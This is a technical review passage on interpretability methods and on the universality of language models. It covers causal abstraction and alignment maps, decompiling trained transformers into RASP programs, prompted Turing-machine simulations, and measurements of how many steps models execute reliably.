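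*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive causal abstraction, requires each variable to have its own separate group of neurons. That is often too strict, because networks can spread a variable over many neurons. For example, suppose the number p represents the prefix parity and the number q represents something else. One neuron might hold p + q and another p − q, so copying either neuron would transfer a mixture of the two. But half the neurons' sum is p and half their difference is q, so a researcher can convert the state into p and q, replace only p, and convert it back.

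A reversible conversion like this is called an alignment map. A common method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find one, often restricting it to rotations. The parity test above doesn't need a map because it copies the position's whole state. But this also transfers everything else the position holds.

### Many explanations for one small network

Even with perfect scores, several explanations can remain possible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and it computed XOR, the parity of two bits. Many formulas compute XOR, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The researchers' search covered 56 such formulas that a network of this depth could implement.

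Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that give the right answers on their own, and found 85 that made no errors. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label its neurons with logic gates that fit the neurons' activity from one layer to the next. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

One neuron can have several labels. Suppose its activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when exactly one is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if every value above 0.2 counts as "on", and AND if only values above 0.7 do.

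Méloux and colleagues also started with two of the possible XOR algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with an interchange accuracy of 1. They found 159 matches, not counting any that were just narrower versions of another. Both algorithms had matches, so interchange accuracy couldn't determine which of the two the network ran.

The problem got worse in larger networks. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

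These counts exaggerate the disagreement. If a circuit still works after one connection is added, the larger version counts as a second circuit, and the same algorithm counts again if it matches different neurons. XOR is also an unusually weak test. Without noise it has only four inputs, which make 16 pairs of base and source. Parity on 20 bits has about a trillion pairs, and a wrong explanation would have to hold for all of them. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on up to four logic gates at once, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

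Méloux and colleagues accept that having several explanations pass may not matter if the aim is to predict or control a network, just as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. It does matter for a claim that a network learned to flip a bit rather than count, but supporting that claim requires ruling out only counting, not every other explanation. Choosing the simplest explanation wouldn't have settled the question in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues instead suggest stricter standards, such as accounting for all of the network's states and giving a reason for leaving out any part of it.

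### When the map does the work

Alignment maps cause a different problem if they can be arbitrarily complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map can match any network perfectly to any algorithm. The assumptions include that different inputs produce different internal states and that every possible output can be reached from some state. Roughly, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the state, calculate the algorithm's variable itself, and, when that variable is edited, convert the new value into a state that produces the required answer.

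This also happened in experiments. On the task with John and Mary, Sutter and colleagues reached an interchange accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do it either.

Restricting maps to linear ones, such as rotations, blocks this proof, but it assumes that networks store their variables linearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* cites strong evidence that networks encode some concepts in other ways. The restriction looks more reasonable for language models. Small recurrent networks have non-linear codes, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) said there were then no known examples of such a code playing the causal role of a variable in a pretrained large language model. Another option is to report the map's complexity along with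 the score. Sutter and colleagues found that the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, so a score is stronger evidence that the model learned the mechanism if a simple map achieves it on the trained network but not on an untrained one.

Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, the language model with the extra gender neuron also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose the neuron's value is −2 for masculine and 2 for feminine, and the value along the verb direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" gives (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1). A linear map can describe each pair by its sum and its difference, the second number minus the first.

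| | Gender | Verb | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man (base) | −2 | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| The woman (source) | 2 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Base with the source's sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Copying only the sum from "woman" into "man" moves the verb direction from −1 to 1, and the model now prefers "are" to "is". The model never uses the gender neuron, so the apparent link between gender and the number of the verb comes from the map.

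Sutter and colleagues found this effect in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that high interchange accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for claiming that a model learned the mechanism.

In 2024 Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion, in which an intervention works through a direction that is inactive in normal use. Wu and colleagues replied that this need not be a fault, partly because the resulting explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the model. That is a fair defence of the method as a way to control models, but it doesn't show what training produced, because a researcher may be controlling the output by a route the network never takes on its own.

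### Translating a trained transformer into a program

Huang and colleagues translated the network's weights into a version of RASP and then deleted as much of the resulting program as they could, rather than choosing a program first and looking for it in the network. They call this decompiling, and it is the reverse of what Tracr does.

The translation starts from the input to the first layer. Let tᵢ be a list of numbers with a 1 for the symbol at position i and 0 everywhere else, and let pᵢ mark the position in the same way. The residual stream at position i is then Etᵢ + Ppᵢ, where the matrices E and P hold the embeddings of symbols and positions. The attention score between positions i and j is

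(Etᵢ + Ppᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (Etⱼ + Ppⱼ)

This multiplies out into four terms, one of which is tᵢᵀ(EᵀQᵀKE)tⱼ. The matrix in brackets has a row and a column for every symbol in the vocabulary, and each entry gives the score between two symbols, so a person can read it directly. Rotating the residual stream leaves this matrix unchanged, but it changes the individual weights that Shen and colleagues compared. The other terms pair symbols with positions or positions with each other.

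Each of the four terms becomes a *select* operation in the program. The head's output becomes two new variables, an average of the symbols and an average of the positions, which later layers treat in the same way. Feed-forward layers become elementwise operations. Huang and colleagues prove that the program gives exactly the same outputs as the transformer if layer normalisation is linear, meaning that multiplying by a fixed number can replace dividing by a standard deviation that varies with the input.

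So every transformer that meets this assumption has an equivalent program, including one that learned nothing useful. The program is usually far too long to be a useful explanation. With four heads, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten if the feed-forward operations are split by input. A one-layer network then becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network becomes one of 16,201,616 lines. The important finding is that some trained networks have very short programs. Huang and colleagues trained networks of both sizes to find the most frequent symbol in a string, and both programs could be reduced to the same three lines. The short program averages the symbols over all positions, uses each symbol's share as its score, and chooses the symbol with the highest score.

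### Pruning and the 90% criterion

To shorten a program, Huang and colleagues attach a trainable switch to each connection. Switching a connection off replaces its signal with a learned constant, which carries no information about the input. Training then minimises

(difference from the original model's output probabilities) + λ × (number of connections left)

so a larger λ gives a shorter but less exact program. Unfolding the entire program first would take too much memory. They therefore prune whole heads and layers, then the paths through them, and finally the separate terms of the attention scores. At the end they try to replace the remaining matrices and feed-forward operations with simple ones from a library, such as "match the same symbol" or "match the previous position".

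A program counts as faithful if it matches the original model's predictions at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. It has to copy the model's mistakes as well as its right answers. The test inputs have up to 150 symbols, although the model's training inputs had at most 50. Huang and colleagues select the shortest program that passes.

Researchers trained models on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. They counted a model as generalising if it was at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols.

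| | Tasks | Some model generalised | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

Decompiling failed on three algorithmic tasks (parity, addition and copying strings with repeated symbols) and on the three languages where no model generalised. Parity and addition are weak comparisons, because those models were only 93.9% and 50% accurate even at training lengths. Copying strings of distinct symbols is a better test, because two models were perfect at training lengths but differed on longer inputs. Decompiling worked on the two-layer model, which was still 99.1% accurate on the longest inputs, and failed on the four-layer model, which scored 0% on them.

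### The programs that came out

The program for copying distinct symbols is an induction head, as theorists had expected. Its first step stores the previous symbol at each position, and its second uses these stored symbols to find the next one to write. Huang and colleagues' method found this program without searching for it specifically.

To sort numbers, the network attends most to the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote. Given 10, 15, 4, 9, it writes 4, 9, 10 and 15, then stops because no larger number remains. The sorting program that Lindner and colleagues compiled with Tracr instead counts how many numbers are smaller than each number. A researcher who tested only for the Tracr program would have missed the method this network learned.

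A four-line program handles brackets nested up to four deep. It averages over all positions so far to get the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and a start marker. The marker occurs once, so its share is the unit for counting brackets. After the marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 1/2 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing brackets. The opening share exceeds the closing share by 1/4, which equals the marker's share, so the depth is one. The network may then open another bracket or close one, but it may not end the sequence.

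Huang and colleagues also trained ten models from different random starts on each of the eight algorithmic tasks that worked. All ten models trained to find the most frequent symbol could be decompiled. Their pruned networks had seven different patterns of connections, but all ten gave the same program. This partly answers the worry that Méloux and colleagues raised, since different circuits can carry out the same program in different places. But seven models that learned to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats gave four different programs.

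### How much do short programs prove?

Some of the match between each program and its model is imitation, because the pruning learns the constants that replace deleted signals and refits the feed-forward operations to recover the model's outputs. But the same procedure failed on most of the models that didn't generalise, so it can't imitate just any network. The 90% criterion compares only final predictions, so interchange interventions on the programs' own variables would be stronger evidence that the networks follow the same steps.

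The link between decompiling and generalising is also looser than the main results suggest. Of the ten models trained from different starts on a task with three interleaved majorities, two decompiled although none generalised. On the task without repeated pairs, all ten generalised but three didn't decompile.

A failure to decompile doesn't show that a network has no simple mechanism. In the five languages where a model generalised but didn't decompile, the obstacle was layer normalisation, which the method couldn't replace with a fixed factor. Parity is especially difficult because a network that used layer normalisation to magnify each symbol's effect would break the method's assumption that a fixed factor can replace it, even if the network's answers were always correct.

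Huang and colleagues tested whether the other models failed only because their behaviour on long inputs was erratic. They took six models that were at least 99.4% accurate at training lengths but poor beyond them, and decompiled them again using only inputs of up to 50 symbols. Three now had matching programs. For the other three, replacing layer normalisation still reduced the match almost to zero. So a network can be nearly perfect on inputs of familiar lengths without having a short program that this method can find.

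All of these networks were small, with one, two or four layers and vectors of at most 256 numbers. They used GPT-2's position codes, and each learned a single formal task. Even in the programs that passed, library operations replaced only about a third of the *select* operations and a fifth of the feed-forward ones, so people still had to interpret much of the rest. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

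### What a claim of learned mechanism should report

Barez and colleagues describe recent calls for interpretability research to make claims that other people can reproduce and could prove false. For a claim that a network learned a particular program, that would mean reporting:

1. The program itself, with every variable and step written out, and the range of inputs it is supposed to cover.
2. The training data and procedure, including any supervision of intermediate steps, and how many training runs produced a network that passed.
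3. Accuracy outside the training range, on inputs chosen to make likely shortcuts fail.
4. The layer, position and direction that hold each variable, and the kind of alignment map used to find them, with results on inputs that played no part in choosing the map.
5. Interchange accuracy on pairs of inputs for which the program and its rivals give different answers, along with the score each rival would get.
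6. The rivals tested, including any that passed.
7. The results of the same search on an untrained network, and for a variable that the network has no reason to use.
8. The share of the network's behaviour that the program reproduces, including its mistakes, and what happens when someone changes the parts that the explanation leaves out.
9. For an extracted program, its length before and after pruning, and which parts the researchers fitted to the network's outputs.

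## What do universality results say about language models in use?

Most universality proofs are about networks whose weights researchers chose by hand. A few are about language models that companies had already trained. For these, researchers leave the weights unchanged and write prompts that make the model carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine. The results depend on special prompts and on software that calls the model repeatedly, so they don't show that a model can reliably follow a long procedure in ordinary use.

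### Twenty-nine prompts for a universal machine

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, to simulate U₁₅,₂, a universal Turing machine with only 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. In state A, for example, the machine leaves the symbol it reads unchanged and moves right, entering state B if the symbol was 0 and staying in A if it was 1.

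Ordinary software stores the tape, the position of the head and one prompt for each state. Each step of the machine then takes one call to the model:

1. The software fetches the prompt for the current state and inserts the symbol under the head.
2. The model outputs what to write, which way to move and which state comes next.
3. The software finds these instructions in the output by simple pattern matching and carries them out.

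In simplified notation, the prompt for state A ends like this when the head is on a 1:

```
result = "write 0, move right, go to B"
if 1 == 1 then result = "write 1, move right, go to A"
print result
```

The model has to recognise that the condition is true and output the second instruction. There are 30 combinations of state and symbol, but one state ignores the symbol, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 with random sampling turned off, and the model was right every time. No other prompt can come up, so this check proves that the whole system simulates U₁₅,₂ on every input, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

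The model performs only a small part of the computation. Every prompt begins with the same 13 solved examples, which are 13 of the 29 cases, so in those cases the model could copy the answer. Even so, Schuurmans describes its behaviour as brittle. Some other models failed, and Flan-U-PaLM couldn't reliably handle conditions with an "else" part.

### Using the text as a queue

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the separate memory and the pattern matching and kept everything in one string of symbols. At each step, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro receives the first two symbols, and the system adds the model's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. The string is therefore a queue, as in Li and Wang's proof. If the model always outputs the first symbol it receives, the string rotates, so 1011 becomes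 0111 and then 1110.

In the simulation of U₁₅,₂, each symbol in the string combines a tape symbol, the machine's state if the head is there, and a marker that helps move the head. The simulation uses 262 symbols and 2,027 rules. The prompt lists all the rules, followed by the two current symbols. Schuurmans and colleagues tested every rule, and Gemini applied each one correctly.

The simulation is slow because the queue moves in only one direction. With n symbols in the string, moving the head one cell to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n calls to the model, or 980,400 calls for 100 symbols. If each call had a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, such a move would fail about 62% of the time.

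Sixteen of the rules output two symbols instead of one, and the system needs them to be universal. Without them the string could never grow, and the system would be no more powerful than a Turing machine confined to the cells its input occupies.

Schuurmans and colleagues also prove that the same loop is universal with a 4-gram model, a table that predicts each word from the three before it. So the universality doesn't depend on anything that makes Gemini better than a table. The experiment does show that training gave Gemini the ability to accurately look up any of 2,027 rules in its prompt.

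They also conjecture that a language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer, and that training only makes its behaviour understandable to people. They call this extreme and haven't proved it. If it is true, we can't infer anything about what a model has learned from its universality.

### A prompt for every program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that there is a single transformer that can compute every computable function if it gets the right prompt. The prompt contains a program for a machine with two tapes, A and B. For example, this program flips the bit under the head on tape A:

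```
0: if A is 1, go to 3
1: write 1 on A
2: halt
3: write 0 on A
4: halt
```

The transformer runs the program by recording its steps in a chain of thought. If a Turing machine needs t steps for a calculation, the transformer needs on the order of t log t tokens. The program is in the input and the weights never change, as in Giannou and colleagues' SUBLEQ machine, but this transformer generates tokens instead of looping.

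Qiu and colleagues present the theorem as a theoretical basis for prompt engineering, the practice of finding prompts that make a model do what one wants. But the transformer in the theorem was constructed for the proof, and it uses hard attention and numbers that need more digits as the run gets longer. The proof doesn't show that any trained model can run programs written in this way, or that a suitable English prompt exists for such a model.

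### Being able to run a program and running it in normal use

The two experiments by Schuurmans and colleagues show that a trained model can execute any program with the right prompt and loop. People who use language models care instead about whether the model correctly carries out a procedure they describe in their own words.

Suppose someone asks Gemini to add two 50-digit numbers. The proof guarantees that the 2,027 rules can produce the sum after an enormous number of calls, but it doesn't establish how often Gemini is right when asked directly. Neither experiment examined the model's internal states, so neither supports a claim about its mechanism.

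### How many steps can a model carry out?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured how well models follow a procedure when they don't have to plan. The prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. The model then gets some of the words and has to keep a running total of their numbers. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total is 12 after "apple" and 7 after "chair".

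If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. The number of steps at which its chance of success falls to s is

H = ln s / ln p

If a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the other steps, its chance of completing a task without error falls to one half after about 69 steps. At 99.9%, this takes about 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point per step therefore lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

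In practice, accuracy per step fell as the task went on. When models received one word at a time and had to answer without reasoning, all but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first word. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 words.

One reason was that models made more mistakes when the conversation contained their earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues showed this by changing a chosen share of the model's previous answers to wrong ones. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on the hundredth word if all the earlier answers were right, but got worse as the share of wrong answers rose. "Thinking" models, which reinforcement learning has trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, didn't have this problem. Deleting the earlier conversation reduced it in other models. The loops that Schuurmans and colleagues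 used avoid it too, because each call starts with a fresh prompt.

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and found the largest number of words each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even very large models managed no more than six. The table shows the results for four thinking models. The last column converts each score into an error rate, assuming that errors are independent and equally likely at every step.

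| Model (2025) | Steps in one response | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These scores don't show that a model went through the list one step at a time, because numbers can be added in any order or in groups. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest tasks that are harder to split up.

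The scores are also out of date. The research organisation METR estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, about the longest its tasks can reliably measure. METR's tasks require planning as well as execution, so they can't replace the word test, but the results suggest that current models would do much better on it.

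### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models on puzzles they could make harder by adding pieces. They compared thinking models with similar models that answer more directly, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3. On easy puzzles, the direct models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the thinking models did better. On the hardest, both kinds scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that both kinds have the same fundamental limitations and that thinking only delays the collapse.

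*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits the language model Claude Opus with most of its writing, objects that the tests didn't separate reasoning from other things, such as the limit on how much a model can write. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves with N disks. If each move takes ten tokens, a full answer takes about 10,000 tokens for 10 disks and 330,000 for 15. A model with a limit of 64,000 tokens can't write the longer answer even if it could work out every move. But the shorter answer fits within the limit, so the limit can't explain a collapse at 10 disks.

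Another objection is that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't get across under the rules if the boat holds only three people, so every answer to these puzzles counted as a failure. This was a mistake in the test, but it doesn't affect the results on the other puzzles.

The comment also argues that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but a simple rule gives each one, while a river-crossing puzzle may take only a few moves that are hard to find.

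Sinha and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that the models must have the right plan, since they start with many correct moves, but eventually make a mistake in carrying it out. A constant error rate per move would be enough to produce a sudden collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model gets 99.9% of moves right, its chance of solving the whole puzzle is 88% with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and less than 2% with 12.

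This calculation shows that a collapse to zero isn't good evidence of a limit on reasoning. It doesn't prove that execution errors caused the collapse, because a model could also begin correctly by recalling a familiar opening. Researchers could find out by looking at where the first mistakes occur. Random slips should be spread across the moves, while a misunderstanding should cause mistakes at the same kinds of move each time.

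The comment recommends accepting other forms of answer, so that tests can separate understanding an algorithm from executing it. For example, a model could write a short program that prints the moves. This would test its understanding of the method more fairly, but would no longer test whether it can carry out a thousand steps itself.

### Putting the model in a loop

Qiao and colleagues call their Turing-complete system an "agent". Software keeps the tape in an external memory, while one transformer selects the next step and another carries it out. Four simple tools check whether to stop, prepare the input for the second transformer, update the memory and extract the answer. The tools are the same for every Turing machine and run in time proportional to the length of their input.

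To simulate a machine that takes t steps, the agent goes through its cycle at most t + 1 times. The transformers have constant depth, and their width is at most proportional to the size of the machine's table of rules, which is the number of its states times the number of its symbols. The transformers therefore only have to apply a finite table, while the memory grows as the calculation requires.

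In the arithmetic experiment, the model chose the next operation in one call and calculated its result in another, while the software only fetched the numbers and put the result back. An expression with 30 operators therefore took about 60 calls to the model. At that length, this loop raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B and 18 for Qwen3-8B, both smaller gains than GLM4.5-air's. On short expressions, the loop sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy, since every call can introduce an error.

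For GLM4.5-air, the loop reduced mathematical errors from 341 to 126, but errors from cut-off answers or invalid formats rose from 11 to 90. The experiment doesn't show why the loop helped. The model did less copying, started each call with a short prompt and computed over many more calls, and any of these could have raised accuracy. All three models are small or no longer current, so the size of the gain may not carry over to newer ones.

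### Which part of the system is universal?

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that what the whole system can compute depends more on the software around the transformer than on the transformer itself. They consider a model with fixed weights, fixed precision and a limited context window, and ask what happens when the text no longer fits in the window. The table shows the most that such a system can compute.

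| How the system handles long text | Greatest computing power |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a summary | A finite-state machine |
| Uses a queue and adds one token per step | A Turing machine with memory proportional to the input length |
| Uses a queue and adds up to two tokens per step | Turing-complete |
| Reads and writes an unlimited memory | Turing-complete |
| Runs Python programs | Turing-complete, whatever the model |

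Summaries are so limiting because only finitely many are possible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and summaries of 1,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible summaries, fewer than the number of strings of 5,001 digits. So some of these strings share a summary, and a system that has kept only the summary of one string can't always tell whether a later string repeats it. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex CLI also summarise older text, but a tool that can save files or run programs doesn't have this limit.

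Replacing the model with something much simpler tests how much it contributes to a system's universality. A lookup table with 29 entries could replace Flan-U-PaLM, and one with 2,027 could replace Gemini. The memory alone wouldn't be universal either, because something has to apply the rules, but a very small set of rules is enough. A system's universality therefore doesn't show that its language model is more capable than a lookup table.

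If the system can run Python, the model has to write a program that does what the user asked for, rather than apply the rules itself. Percepta's interpreter would move the execution from outside software into a transformer's weights, but neither design guarantees that the program is correct.
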